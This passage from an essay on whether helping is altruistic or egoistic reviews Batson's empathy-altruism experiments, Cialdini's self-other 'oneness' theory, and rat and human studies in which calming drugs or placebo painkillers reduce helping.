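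Batson and six colleagues tested this in the first of five studies published in 1988. The researchers led participants to expect that they could spare another person electric shocks, without risk or sacrifice to themselves. Half of the participants later learned that, by chance, they would not get to help. Half of each group also learned that, again by chance, the other person would no longer receive the shocks. The researchers then measured how participants' moods had changed. The table gives the predictions for people with high empathy.

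| What participants learned | If they want credit for helping | If they want the person spared |
|---|---|---|
| They can help, and the shocks are still due | Mood improves | Mood improves |
| They can help, but the shocks are already off | Less credit to gain | Mood improves |
| They cannot help, but the shocks are already off | Mood worsens | Mood improves |
| They cannot help, and the shocks are still due | Mood worsens | No improvement |

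The moods of the high-empathy participants matched the right-hand column. Their moods improved more in the three situations where the person escaped the shocks than in the one where the person did not, regardless of who or what prevented the shocks. Participants with little empathy showed no reliable pattern of this kind.

So empathic people are pleased when someone else, or luck, solves the problem. This is strong evidence that they weren't seeking credit, because people who wanted credit would be disappointed. It is weaker evidence that their goal was the other person's welfare, because someone who only wanted their own distress to stop would also cheer up when the shocks were called off.

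In another of the 1988 studies, researchers examined what empathic people were thinking about while they decided whether to help. Participants heard about the young woman who was struggling to keep her orphaned brother and sister from being put up for adoption. While deciding whether to help her, they did a Stroop task, in which they named the ink colors of four kinds of words. People are slower to name the color when a word's meaning is already on their minds.

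| Kind of word | Words |
|---|---|
| Rewards | nice, proud, honor, praise |
| Punishments | duty, guilt, shame, oblige |
| The young woman's need | loss, needy, adopt, tragic |
| Neutral | pair, clean, extra, smooth |

Among high-empathy participants, those who were slower on the words about her need were more likely to help. Slowness on the reward or punishment words was not associated with more helping. Batson and Shaw take this to mean that the helpers were thinking about her and not about how helping would benefit them.

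The method is clever because people cannot easily fake their responses to look kind. But what people think about may not reveal their ultimate goals. The woman who goes to Main Street for an espresso may spend the whole walk thinking about the traffic, and a man who wants relief from his own distress has to think about the other person's trouble to end it. The study counts most heavily against motives such as pride and shame, which had words on its list. The list had no words for the helper's own sadness, so the study is weaker evidence against a wish to relieve it.

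In the remaining three studies of 1988, a good excuse did not reduce empathic people's helping. These studies do not test Cialdini's theory, because an excuse can remove guilt without lifting a sad mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that Batson's experiments do not rule out the possibility that people help to avoid punishment by God. His team could hide a refusal from the experimenter and the person in need, but many people believe in a God who sees everything and expects them to help. They might doubt that God would accept the excuse that most other students had refused too.

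Fear of God would explain the results of the empathy-altruism experiments only if people also expect God to be stricter about helping those they feel sorry for. People with such beliefs could be numerous in an American student sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* call it surprising that Batson's group has not explored this possibility, since they have studied religion and helping. The group found that two common religious orientations among Christian participants went with more helping, and concluded that the motive was egoistic.

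### The pleasure of good news

The 1988 mood study fits a different selfish motive very well. If empathic people cheer up whenever the other person's trouble ends, perhaps they help for that pleasure. Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed this in 1989 and called it empathic joy. They argued that someone who feels concern for a person in distress "helps in order to be happy", and that the happiness comes from hearing of the other person's relief and sharing in it.

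Smith and his colleagues told some participants that they would learn how their help had worked out, and told others that they would not. The researchers expected empathic participants to help more than others only when news was coming. The empathic participants helped more in both cases, as Batson would predict. But one of the checks on the procedure had failed, so the researchers set this comparison aside. Instead, they subtracted each participant's self-reported distress from their self-reported empathy and split the group at the median. In this analysis, people with more empathy relative to distress helped no more than the rest when no news was coming, as the joy theory predicts.

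Batson and Shaw doubt that the difference between two self-reports is a valid measure in this procedure. When researchers sort people by their feelings, the groups may differ in other ways too, a problem that also affects Batson's own 1983 studies of distress and empathy. Batson and Shaw lean towards their own reading, but with little confidence, and conclude that the joy theory needs more testing.

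Batson and five colleagues reported three further experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In the first, participants with high or low empathy for a young woman in need had a chance to help her, and again only some of them expected to hear whether she had improved. The results did not fit the joy theory's prediction and were consistent with Batson's theory.

In the other two experiments, participants had no chance to help. They heard an interview with a person in need and then chose between hearing a second interview with the same person and an interview with somebody else. Before choosing, they read a supposed expert estimate of the chance that the person's situation would have improved a good deal by the second interview. The estimate was 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on the participant.

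Someone seeking the joy of good news should be more interested in a second interview with the person when her chance of improvement is higher. Suppose good news is worth 10 units of pleasure, bad news −5 and the other interview 0. The expected value of hearing from her again is then −2 at a 20% chance of improvement, 2.5 at 50% and 7 at 80%, so a joy-seeker should avoid the second interview at 20% and be keenest at 80%. Someone who cares about her should want to know how she is doing in all three cases.

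High-empathy participants chose to hear from the person again more often than low-empathy participants, but their interest did not rise steadily as good news became more likely. Low-empathy participants showed a weak sign of such a rise, so the people who like a happy ending may be those with little concern. The result is also hard to explain with the mood theory, because a sad person who wants to feel better has little reason to choose an interview that will probably be depressing.

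Choosing an interview is quite different from choosing to help, though, and not knowing can be unpleasant too. Someone worried about a friend's test results may want to hear them even if she expects the worst, partly so that she can stop wondering. May notes that the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson do not think these experiments rule out the joy theory, and that Batson disputes their criticism.

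### A sadness that only her recovery can end

In 1991 Cialdini objected to Batson's "one-at-a-time pattern of assault on egoistic alternatives", because when an experiment blocks one selfish motive, another could still produce the helping. Batson has since replied that whenever he tested a new motive, he took care that the ones he had already rejected could not explain the results. He adds that several later experiments addressed all five selfish motives together and gave no support to the idea that different ones explain the helping in different experiments.

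Sober and Wilson's own objection is harder to answer. In *Unto Others* (1998) they argue on evolutionary grounds that egoism is false, but they deny that Batson's experiments show it. They accept that empathic people do not help just to be in a better mood. But they say that people who are sad are usually sad about something, so "any old pleasant experience" will not console them. A mother whose son is in hospital does not stop being sad because she has won a raffle. She may still want, above all, to end her own sadness, and believe that only his recovery will end it.

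On this view, the happy video was the wrong kind of comfort. Batson replied in 2000 that Sober and Wilson had only restated the theory that people help to end unpleasant arousal, and that the escape experiments had already refuted it. May thinks this reply is inadequate. The escape experiments refute the idea that empathic distress stops once people get away from its source, as the noise of an annoying machine does. The sadness Sober and Wilson describe could persist after people leave, in which case an easy exit would not tempt them.

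May considers two beliefs that Sober and Wilson might attribute to empathic people, and doubts both. The first is that the video would cheer them up less than helping would. Batson's team had checked that participants expected the video to work, and May sees no independent reason to suppose that they thought it inferior. The second is the mistaken belief that only the other person's recovery can improve their mood. May finds this far-fetched, because almost everyone knows that moods can improve in many ways. He compares it to an experiment in which people who have just heard a joke choose to watch a comedy. It would be odd to say that they want any entertainment and wrongly think that only a comedy can provide it. More plausibly, the joke has made them want a comedy.

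I would not rely on that comparison alone, since it is less odd for a sad person than for a bored person to think that only one thing will help.

Stocks and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their empathic participants still helped more than others when they expected to forget the person's suffering. If those participants had only wanted to stop being sad, forgetting would have worked as well as the person's recovery.

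Sober and Wilson can keep their explanation by changing the desire instead of the belief. The empathic person would then want relief from this particular sadness, specifically through an improvement in the other person's situation. Neither winning a raffle nor forgetting would satisfy that desire. According to May, Sober has said in private correspondence that this is the desire they have in mind.

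The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats John Aubrey's story that Thomas Hobbes once gave money to a beggar and explained that it relieved his own distress as well as the beggar's. If any relief would have done, Hobbes could have looked away or eaten a good dinner instead. But if he had the desire that Sober and Wilson describe, only an improvement in the beggar's situation would have satisfied him. He would then have behaved like an altruist in every experiment that offered a way to leave, an excuse not to help, or something else to improve his mood.

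Hobbes and an altruist would still differ over a recovery they never heard about. The altruist would have what he wanted, but Hobbes would not, because he would feel no relief. The experiments that withheld news come closest to testing this, and in Batson's version the results did not favor the selfish explanation. But a helper who expects no news can still assume the help will work, and feel better as soon as he has given it.

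## Do we help others because we see ourselves in them?

Batson and the egoists discussed so far all assumed that the helper and the sufferer are separate people. By 1997 Cialdini had a theory that dropped this assumption. If the man on the platform sees the crying woman as partly himself, he may be looking after himself when he comforts her, and offering him an exit or a cheerful video would not reveal this.

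Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), call the sense of a shared or merged identity with another person "oneness". They mean that people's ideas of themselves merge, not their bodies. A husband may wince when his wife stubs her toe, but he feels nothing in his own toe.

Cialdini and his colleagues think oneness arises from taking the other person's perspective, or from noticing kinship, friendship, similarity or familiarity, all of which tend to indicate shared genes. Batson and Shaw had named the same conditions as sources of empathic concern, so Cialdini expects oneness wherever Batson expects concern. The experiments on escape and mood had not measured oneness, so oneness could have caused the helping.

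The argument from genes is the weaker part of the theory. Cialdini and colleagues infer that helping a relative is not selfless because it can spread copies of one's own genes, but natural selection may have favoured parents who want their children to do well for the children's own sake. Batson, who traces concern to parental care, predicts in his essay for the National Humanities Center that tender feelings for strangers will depend on how much the strangers resemble one's children, not oneself.

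### An eviction, two orphans and a phone call

In the first of three studies, 90 students at Arizona State University each wrote a description of someone of their own sex. Depending on the condition, this was a near stranger they would not greet on campus, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative. The students then imagined that this person had just been evicted and chose one of seven offers of help. Each offer's helping score was based on other students' ratings of how burdensome it was. Handing over an apartment guide scored 0.6, driving the person around for a few hours to look for apartments scored 2.9, and letting the person move in rent-free scored 8.3.

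Students also rated their concern, distress and sadness, and answered two questions about oneness. For the first, they chose which of seven pairs of circles, each pair overlapping more than the last, best described their relationship with the evicted person. For the second, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they would use the word "we" to describe themselves and that person. The table gives the average scores.

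| | Near stranger | Acquaintance | Good friend | Close relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 1.20 | 4.13 | 6.63 | 6.89 |
| Empathic concern | 3.04 | 4.36 | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| Oneness | 1.52 | 3.16 | 4.52 | 4.57 |

Students offered much more help to a friend than to an acquaintance, though they felt no more concern for the friend. They did feel more oneness with the friend, so oneness fits this difference better. But Batson claims only that concern affects helping when the relationship stays the same.

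Cialdini and colleagues used regression to estimate how helping changes with one rating while the others stay fixed. They were in effect comparing students who felt equally at one with the evicted person to see whether those with more concern offered more help. The second study, with 74 students, replaced the eviction with a death that left two children without a home, and the offers ranged from a $10 donation to raising the children. The third, with 263 students, used the eviction, the orphans and someone who needed to make a phone call, which was a minor problem.

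The table shows how many points the helping score rose for each extra point of concern as the researchers added other ratings to the calculation. The last column gives the same figure for oneness.

| Study and situation | Concern alone | Adding distress and sadness | Adding oneness as well | Oneness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, eviction | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| 2, orphans | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
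| 3, phone call | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 3, eviction | 1.09 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 3, orphans | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

Concern predicted helping in every case until the researchers accounted for oneness, after which it was no longer a statistically significant predictor. Oneness remained significant throughout. Cialdini and colleagues conclude that concern only appeared to cause helping because it accompanies oneness. In their view, concern is a signal of oneness. A man who feels tenderness for a woman recognizes from that feeling that he has something of himself in her, and he helps her because of that.

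Cialdini and colleagues also fitted a single model to all three situations in the third study. Of the four feelings, only oneness linked the closeness of the relationship to helping. A more serious need increased concern but not oneness, and it increased helping in a way that none of the ratings explained. They accept that oneness is not the only influence on helping.

Concern may not have dropped out as completely as they suggest. Each of the five leftover figures in the fourth column could easily be due to chance, but all five are positive and come from separate groups of students. Combining their test statistics gives only about a 2% probability of a result this strong if concern made no difference. In the second study, the true figure for concern could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 1.0, a range that includes the figure for oneness. Oneness accounts for most of the association between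 concern and helping in these studies, but probably not all of it. Cialdini could reply that two quick questions measure oneness imperfectly, so some of its effect is attributed to concern.

A more serious difficulty is that both questions are about the relationship. People who are close will choose overlapping circles and say "we" whether or not they confuse themselves with each other. A student may offer a sibling a room out of love, duty or habit, and any of these would go with a high score. The problem is worse in the second study, which reused the ratings from the first. Students therefore apparently rated their oneness with the children's dead parent, not with the children they would be helping. Loyalty to a dead friend would explain that result as well as merging does.

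Batson's experiments were about strangers, so the best evidence for Cialdini's view comes from the 80 students in the third study who had described a near stranger. Among them, concern no longer predicted helping once the analysis included oneness, which did predict it. Yet their oneness scores averaged only 2.2 to 2.4 in the three situations, on a scale that starts at 1, which indicates some sense of connection but hardly a merged identity.

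The students also only said what they would do for someone whose trouble they imagined. Cialdini and colleagues answer that their results matched those of experiments with real opportunities to help until they added oneness to the analysis.

### Batson's reply and the exchange that followed

Batson and five colleagues responded in the same issue of the journal with two experiments that varied empathy and group membership separately. They told half of their participants to imagine how a student in need felt and the other half to remain objective. Within each half, some learned that the student attended their own university and others a rival one. If people help others because they see them as part of "us", empathy should increase helping less when the student attends a rival university.

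According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the researchers measured merging in three ways: they used the circles, asked participants how similar the student was to them, and had participants rate themselves and the student on a list of attributes. If a participant rated herself 7, 5 and 8 and the student 6, 5 and 4, the differences would be 1, 0 and 4, averaging about 1.7. A smaller average meant more merging. Empathic participants helped more regardless of the student's group, and merging did not explain the extra help.

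Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues (1997), in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?*, objected that Batson's team had not considered the plausible alternatives to altruism, measured them reliably, and tested whether empathy still predicted helping after controlling for all of them at once. Using new data and reanalyses of old data, they argued that self-other overlap underlies costly helping and that empathy by itself leads at best to "superficial helping". Batson defended his conclusion in a further reply.

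The 1997 studies had relied on existing differences. Maner, Luce and colleagues addressed this weakness in *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping: Still no evidence for altruism* (2002) by using perspective-taking instructions like Batson's. Concern was again associated with helping, but the association disappeared once the researchers controlled for oneness and negative feelings.

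Later work also casts doubt on Batson's finding that group membership makes no difference. In the two experiments of *Empathy-motivated helping* (2006), empathy had a stronger effect on people's intentions to help when the person in need belonged to their own group, whether that was a cultural group or one the researchers had just created in the laboratory. These results do not show, however, that helpers see themselves in the other person.

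Cialdini's side relies on statistical adjustment, which cannot show whether feeling at one with someone makes people care or caring makes them feel at one. A mother could mark the overlapping circles simply because she loves her son. Cialdini and colleagues' own analyses suggested that concern and oneness influence each other, but they could not test this formally. By 1995 Batson and his colleagues had come to see concern as a signal that one values the other person's welfare. Cialdini and colleagues accept that people value it, but say they do so because they see themselves in the other person.

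A 1978 experiment helps somewhat here because it changed what people felt without changing the relationship. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* (Miyazono and Inarimori, 2021) describes how participants took a harmless capsule and heard a made-up news report about Katie Banks, a young woman struggling after her parents' deaths. Those told to imagine how she felt were more likely to help if they believed the capsule was relaxing than if they believed it was arousing. People in the second group presumably attributed their emotion to the capsule rather than to concern. Both groups had taken Katie's perspective, so if that alone produced the oneness that makes people help, they should have helped equally often. Cialdini can reply that without the feeling, people miss the signal that she is partly themselves, but this makes oneness hard to separate from concern in any experiment.

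### Would merging be selfish?

Cialdini and colleagues call help that comes from oneness "nonaltruistic", not egoistic, because they think the contrast between selfish and selfless loses its meaning when self and other overlap. Batson agrees that his hypothesis requires helpers to see themselves and the other person as two individuals. But if helpers did not see themselves this way, that would not prove egoism, because a goal that is neither selfish nor selfless would refute egoism too.

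Whether people ever lose the distinction between themselves and others depends on what "the same" means. Two mugs from one set are alike but are still two mugs, whereas a woman is the same person at 70 as she was at 30, however different she looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that only the second kind of sameness matters here. If the woman saves at 30 for her old age, she is being prudent, not generous. Questions about similarity and shared attributes test whether people think they are like someone, and it is unclear what the circles and the "we" question test. None of these measures shows that a helper thinks he is the person he helps.

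People in different cultures describe themselves differently, but this doesn't mean that they confuse themselves with others. When asked "Who am I?" fifteen times, people in many non-Western societies mention their roles and relationships, such as being a father's youngest son. A man who thinks of himself this way can still tell whether he or his father has a toothache.

Francis Hutcheson considered and rejected a version of the merging theory in 1725, imagining an opponent who says that parents love only their own likeness in their children. *Egoism, Empathy, and Self-Other Merging* (May, 2011) sets out what the modern theory might mean and argues that no version gives a selfish explanation of helping. On one version, the man on the platform believes he exists in two bodies, his and the woman's. That would explain why he helps her, but it would be a delusion, and there is no reason to think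 empathy produces it.

Perhaps, then, the boundary between them is blurred in his mind but not erased. To help her, he still has to know that the person in trouble is on the next bench. May compares this to reaching for a cup of coffee, which requires thinking of the cup as separate from oneself. If he knows that she is someone else and her welfare is at least part of his ultimate goal, his motive is at least partly altruistic. If he knows it and helps her only to benefit himself, the idea of merging adds nothing to the older theories that people help for selfish reasons.

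A helper might also think that the person he helps shares some of his qualities, such as his age or his shyness. But sharing a quality with her does not make her relief his own. May allows that the motive might count as selfish if the helper took her happiness to be literally his, but the similarities that arouse empathy are usually not similarities in welfare. May adds that egoists who accept partly altruistic motives can no longer claim that their theory is simpler.

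Each of Yoshida and Man's coupled agents combines its own welfare and its partner's in a single drive, D_self + w·D_partner, without mistaking one body for the other. If w is 1, a hungry agent with an energy of −0.6 and a well-fed partner has a drive of 0.36, and so does a well-fed agent whose partner is at −0.6. The hungry agent lowers its drive by eating and the well-fed agent by passing the food, so an agent cannot tell what to do from the total alone. It also needs to track whose energy is low, which the agents that oversupplied their partners could not do.

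Miyazono and Inarimori think May's reading of Cialdini is uncharitable. On their reading, someone who empathizes with a stranger comes to see the two of them as a group, and the stranger's welfare becomes part of "our" welfare. The man on the platform thinks of the woman as one of us, without believing that he is her, much as a father who is proud of his daughter's prize thinks of her success as partly the family's.

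They base this on experiments from around 1970, in which people divided money among others after being told they preferred the paintings of either Klee or Kandinsky. Researchers had assigned the preferences at random, yet people favored those who supposedly shared theirs. The women who heard that Elaine had interests like their own were in a similar position.

Miyazono and Inarimori call such help altruistic at the individual level, because the helper aims at the other person's welfare and not their own, and egoistic at the group level, because the other person's welfare matters as part of the group's. Since it is part of the group's welfare, they do not think the helper wants it only as a means to the group's welfare. This help would be altruistic by Batson's definition, which concerns individuals.

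One objection is that people feel for strangers with whom they share no group, such as starving children in a distant country. Miyazono and Inarimori answer that imagining a child's suffering may create a group of those who share that suffering, or that people may help in such cases because of reasoning rather than empathy. But if imagining someone's suffering is enough to make that person one of us, the group can include anyone we feel sorry for, and the theory makes the same predictions as Batson's about whom people will help.

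## What happens to helping when the helper's own distress is dulled

On a homeostatic account, people help because someone else's trouble has upset their own balance, so anyone who could watch calmly would have no reason to act. Similarly, Yoshida and Man's agents let their partners starve when the partner's hunger did not count in their own drive. Researchers can test this account by making the helper calmer. In the second Elaine experiment, the pill only changed what the women thought was causing their uneasiness. Later studies have used drugs, and placebos that people believed were drugs, to reduce the bad feeling itself.

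Many of these studies use rats. Rats cannot suspect that the victim is fictional and do not try to look kind for the experimenter, but they also cannot report what they feel.

### Freeing a trapped cagemate

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put a rat in an arena with its cagemate trapped in a plastic tube. The free rat could release the other by tipping over the tube's door, which took some force. The researchers gave no training or reward and ran one session a day for 12 days. Of 30 free rats, 23 learned to open the door, after about a week on average, and by the end they opened it within minutes. In the control groups, the tube was empty, held a toy rat, or was empty while the cagemate sat free behind a screen. Only 5 of those 40 rats came to open the door regularly.

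In another test, the arena had two tubes, one with the cagemate and one with five chocolate chips. The rats opened both about equally fast, and in half of the trials they shared the chocolate with the cagemate they had released.

The rats that freed a trapped cagemate might have been trying to silence its alarm calls. The researchers thought this unlikely because they found such calls in only about 15% of their recordings. They concluded that rats free a cagemate "to end distress, either their own or that of the trapped rat", which leaves open whose distress motivates them.

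### Do rats just want company?

Rats like being with other rats, so the free rat may have opened the door for company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had tried to rule this out by testing nine rats with a tube that opened into a separate area, so the two animals could not meet afterwards. The nine kept opening the door for a cagemate for weeks, but stopped opening it when the tube was empty.

However, all nine rats had already spent 12 days freeing a cagemate they could then play with. In 2014, critics reported that rats did not learn to open the door if they started with the version that kept the two rats apart after the release. Rats that had already learned to open the door kept touching it even when this freed nobody. Freed rats also often went back into the tube, so they may not have minded being trapped much.

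Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Motivations for Helping Behavior in Rodents*, found something similar with a door that opened when the free rat touched a sensor five times. Rats that could join the trapped rat afterwards kept opening the door quickly. Rats that could not join it took longer each session and finally stopped. But the researchers had taught all the rats to use the sensor by putting chocolate in the tube, so the rats that could not join the trapped rat may have stopped because they no longer got chocolate.

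Other results are hard to explain by a wish for company. In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, 5 of 8 rats regularly freed a cagemate and 4 of 8 freed a stranger of another strain, even though they could not touch the rat they released. Sato, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific*, found that rats quickly learned to let a cagemate out of a pool of water, but did not open the door when the pool was dry, although the cagemate was behind it.

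Company probably helps to keep the behavior going, but the other rat's trouble matters too. Opening the door is poor evidence of kindness by itself, because in *Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice*, mice lacking part of a brain receptor freed their cagemates and then attacked or ignored them.

### A drug against anxiety

Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, repeated the original test after injecting the free rats with midazolam, a drug doctors use to calm anxious patients. Other rats got salt water, no injection, or nadolol, which blocks some bodily effects of stress, such as a racing heart, but does not enter the brain. Each of these groups had 16 free rats. Three other groups of eight faced a tube of chocolate instead of a cagemate. The table gives the average number of days, out of 12, on which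 a rat opened the door.

| Injection before each session | Cagemate in the tube | Chocolate in the tube |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | – |
| Salt water | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Nadolol | 4.3 | – |
| Midazolam, low dose | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, high dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Rats on the high dose hardly ever freed their cagemates, but they still opened the door for chocolate, so the drug had not made them too sleepy or clumsy to open it. Nadolol made no difference. Rats therefore do not seem to need a racing heart to help, although the Piliavins' theory of bystanders began with this kind of bodily arousal.

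The rats' behavior after a first success fits the homeostatic account well. Rats without an injection that had opened the door opened it again the next day in 78 of 81 cases, compared with 4 of 14 for rats on the high dose. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an act is rewarding because it lowers the drive. A calm rat has little drive to lower, so freeing the cagemate would bring it little reward and give it no reason to repeat the act.

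The evidence has some gaps. At the low dose, the rats freed their cagemates about as often as rats injected with salt water, although they did not become reliably faster over the 12 days. Midazolam may also make food taste better, as the 2016 paper notes, and a stronger appetite for chocolate could have hidden a general loss of interest in opening doors. The experiment also does not fully answer critics who say that rats want company. The researchers argue that drugged rats would have opened the door for company as readily as for chocolate, but this assumes the drug did not affect their wish for company. Drugs of this type can reduce the action of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behavior.

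Drugs with different effects can also reduce helping. MDMA is known for making people feel close to each other, yet *The entactogen MDMA (3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, "Ecstasy") disrupts helping behaviour* reports that it made rats worse at rescuing a soaked companion. So a drop in helping doesn't reliably show that a drug has removed distress.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the midazolam result. *Body-budgeting in rats*, a page on the How Emotions Are Made website, says that freeing a cagemate "lifts the burden on their body budget", which is close to a homeostatic theory. It adds that the act lowers the stress hormone corticosterone, but the 2016 experiments did not measure the hormone after a rescue. Peggy Mason, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that "the rats help each other because they care" (*Anti-Anxiety Medication Limits Empathetic Behavior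 in Rats*).

Ketterer-Sykes, Saraceno and colleagues, in *Anxiolytic treatment of a trapped rat reduces helping*, drugged the trapped rat instead of the helper. Free rats helped less when the trapped rat had received a calming drug and more when it had received a drug that causes anxiety, so they were evidently responding to its state. But a calm victim is both less upsetting to watch and less in need of help, so the result is consistent with both Batson's account and the Piliavins'.

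### When distress gets in the way

The 2016 team taped the tube shut for 40 minutes, so that 20 free rats had to stay with a cagemate they could not release, and measured how much each free rat's corticosterone rose. Over the next 12 days they ran the usual test. Rats with a larger hormone response took longer to open the door, and the response accounted for about half of the variation in speed. If rats help to relieve their own distress, the opposite would be expected, because the most distressed should gain the most by helping.

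The researchers suggest that helping follows an inverted U, with moderate stress best, because a rat that feels nothing does not try to help and one that feels too much cannot act. Their two experiments do not establish this curve. The low end comes from a drug and the high end from a hormone, and the researchers say that a calmed rat is not the same as a rat with a small hormone response. Temperament may also play a part. In the 2011 study, the rats that became openers had been quicker to approach the edge of an open cage in an earlier test of boldness.

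Two teams have given rats a way to escape another rat's distress, much as Batson did for the women watching Elaine. In *Helping Behavior in Rats (Rattus norvegicus) When an Escape Alternative Is Present*, Carvalheiro, Seara-Cardoso and colleagues (2019) added a dark compartment where the free rat could get away from its trapped cagemate, since rodents avoid bright places. All but one of the rats still learned to open the tube, though they took significantly longer than rats with no escape. The delay may mean that escaping satisfied part of their motive for helping, or only that they liked being in the dark. The trapped rat's struggling did not affect how soon the free rat opened the tube. Free rats opened it sooner when both animals explored more, which Carvalheiro and colleagues interpret as a sign of positive feelings.

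Han and colleagues also gave some of their rats access to a dark room. Among rats that could not join the trapped rat after freeing it, those with a dark room kept helping, while those without one stopped. An escape motive predicts the opposite. Han's team thinks the room relieved the rats' distress, which made it easier for them to keep helping.

Shared distress does not always lead to help. *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on experiments with mice, explains that another animal's distress can make an observer flee or approach, and that the observer's brain must link the feeling to a suitable action before the observer can help. Yoshida and Man's agents did not have this problem, because more distress always meant a larger reward for feeding the partner.

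### Painkillers and other people's pain

In people, researchers have mostly dulled pain rather than anxiety. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) persuaded 49 participants in Vienna that an inactive pill was a powerful painkiller, and compared them with a control group of 53. Everyone received painful electric shocks and saw another person receive them. The placebo group rated their own pain about 0.8 standard deviations lower than the control group did. They also rated the other person's pain about 0.5 lower, and the unpleasantness of witnessing it about 0.4 lower.

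In a second experiment, 50 people went through the placebo procedure, and half of them also took naltrexone, which blocks the receptors that opioid painkillers act on. With naltrexone, the ratings of both kinds of pain were higher again. Rütgen and colleagues conclude that feeling pain and empathizing with it involve some of the same brain processes.

The researchers had told participants that the pill did nothing for the other person, but people who felt less pain still thought the other person was in less pain. The placebo had reduced both their own distress and their estimate of how much help the other person needed.

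A real painkiller appears to do the same. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes an experiment in which students took either 1,000 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo, without knowing which, and then heard short blasts of loud noise. Those who took the drug found the noise less unpleasant and thought it would be less unpleasant for others. They also reported both less personal distress and less empathic concern for other people hearing the noise. Batson's theory and the distress theory would therefore both predict that they would help less.

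Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019), in *A Social Analgesic?*, found that acetaminophen also reduced people's empathy for others' good fortune in imagined situations, though they say the finding needs replication. If it holds up, the drug's effect is not limited to distress, since being pleased for somebody is not distressing.

Follow-up studies that used a placebo gel on one part of the body instead of a pill did not find the placebo effect on empathy, according to Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*. Hartmann's team did not find it either, even though they used a pill.

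### Squeezing a handle to spare someone shocks

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether a placebo painkiller changes what people do as well as what they feel. They compared 45 people who had taken the placebo with 45 who had not. In each of 75 rounds, a participant could either rest while another person supposedly got six painful shocks, or squeeze a handle at 30% to 70% of their full strength to spare the person one to five of them. The other person was an actor who received no shocks.

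The placebo group chose to help less often than the control group when squeezing would prevent a single shock, but the groups did not differ significantly when it would prevent more. Those in the placebo group who did squeeze used slightly less force than the control group, averaging 0.43 against 0.44 on the researchers' measure. The two groups were equally strong, and they tried about equally hard when they could win money for themselves.

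These effects are small, and the groups differed in more than their sensitivity to pain. The control group took no pill. The researchers also replaced anyone the placebo did not work on, so the placebo group contained only people who respond well to suggestion.

The result is also hard to attribute to dulled distress, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how much pain they thought the other person felt or in how unpleasant they found it to watch. When Hartmann and colleagues compared individuals, they found that people whose own pain had dropped more were less upset by the other's pain, and that people who were less upset chose to help slightly less often (a correlation of 0.22). They had not planned these analyses, and all sides already accept that feelings and helping are correlated.

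In this experiment, how much the other person needed help seems to have mattered much more than the placebo. When people could spare someone five shocks, those on the supposed painkiller helped as much as anyone else. People can see that five shocks are worth preventing without feeling much discomfort themselves.

### Why a calmer helper might help less

If a drug reduces both distress and helping, and no other effect of the drug explains the drop in helping, then distress is one of the causes of helping. In PsyPost's *Oxytocin pathways in the brain fuel spontaneous helping behavior in mice*, a scientist named Chen describes mice that lick an unconscious companion, which speeds its recovery. Because emotional stress in the awake mouse seems to be the main motivator, Chen goes further and suggests that helping "might stem from self-preservation instincts rather than pure altruism". But stress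 could trigger the licking whether the mouse seeks its own relief or its companion's recovery.

A drug could reduce helping by leaving the helper with less discomfort to relieve, as the homeostatic account requires. It could also make the other's need look smaller, as the placebo did in Rütgen's experiments, which would lead even a purely altruistic person to help less. Or it could weaken sympathy, as acetaminophen did. The 2016 rat study does not favor the first explanation over the second. Its researchers think midazolam blunted how the free rat processed signals from the trapped one, so the drugged rat may hardly have noticed the other's distress.

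In Yoshida and Man's equation, a drug that made an agent care less about its partner's need could look much the same from outside as one that made the need seem smaller. With a weight of one half on the partner's state, a partner with an energy of −0.6 gives a well-fed agent a drive of 0.18. Halving the weight would reduce the drive to 0.09, and so would making the partner's energy appear to be about −0.42. Either change would leave the agent with half as much reason to give up its food.

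To separate these explanations, researchers would need a drug that removes personal distress but leaves sympathy and the perception of need unchanged. If people on the drug stopped helping, that would strongly support the Piliavins' theory. If they kept helping, distress would not be necessary for helping.

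## Can a desire that starts in one's own discomfort be about someone else?

Suppose researchers gave the man on the platform such a drug before the woman began to cry, and he read his newspaper to the end instead of getting up. That would show that distress normally gets him off the bench, but not what he wants once he is on his feet. In the same way, the smell of bread can make a passer-by want a roll rather than an end to the smell.

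"He helped her because her crying distressed him" can mean at least four things.

| What the sentence may mean | Is his help egoistic? |
|---|---|
| Distress caused him to want her to be all right | No |
| Relief rewarded him for comforting people in the past, and so taught him to want them comforted | No, if he now wants it for its own sake |
| Relief is what he wants, and comforting her is his way of getting it | Yes, by definition |
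| He would stop wanting to help her if his distress stopped | Not for that reason alone |

*Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (Stich, 2006) calls a desire instrumental if practical reasoning from another desire and a belief produces or sustains it, as with the woman who wants to go to Main Street for her espresso. Distress is neither a desire nor a belief, so it can cause a desire without making that desire instrumental.

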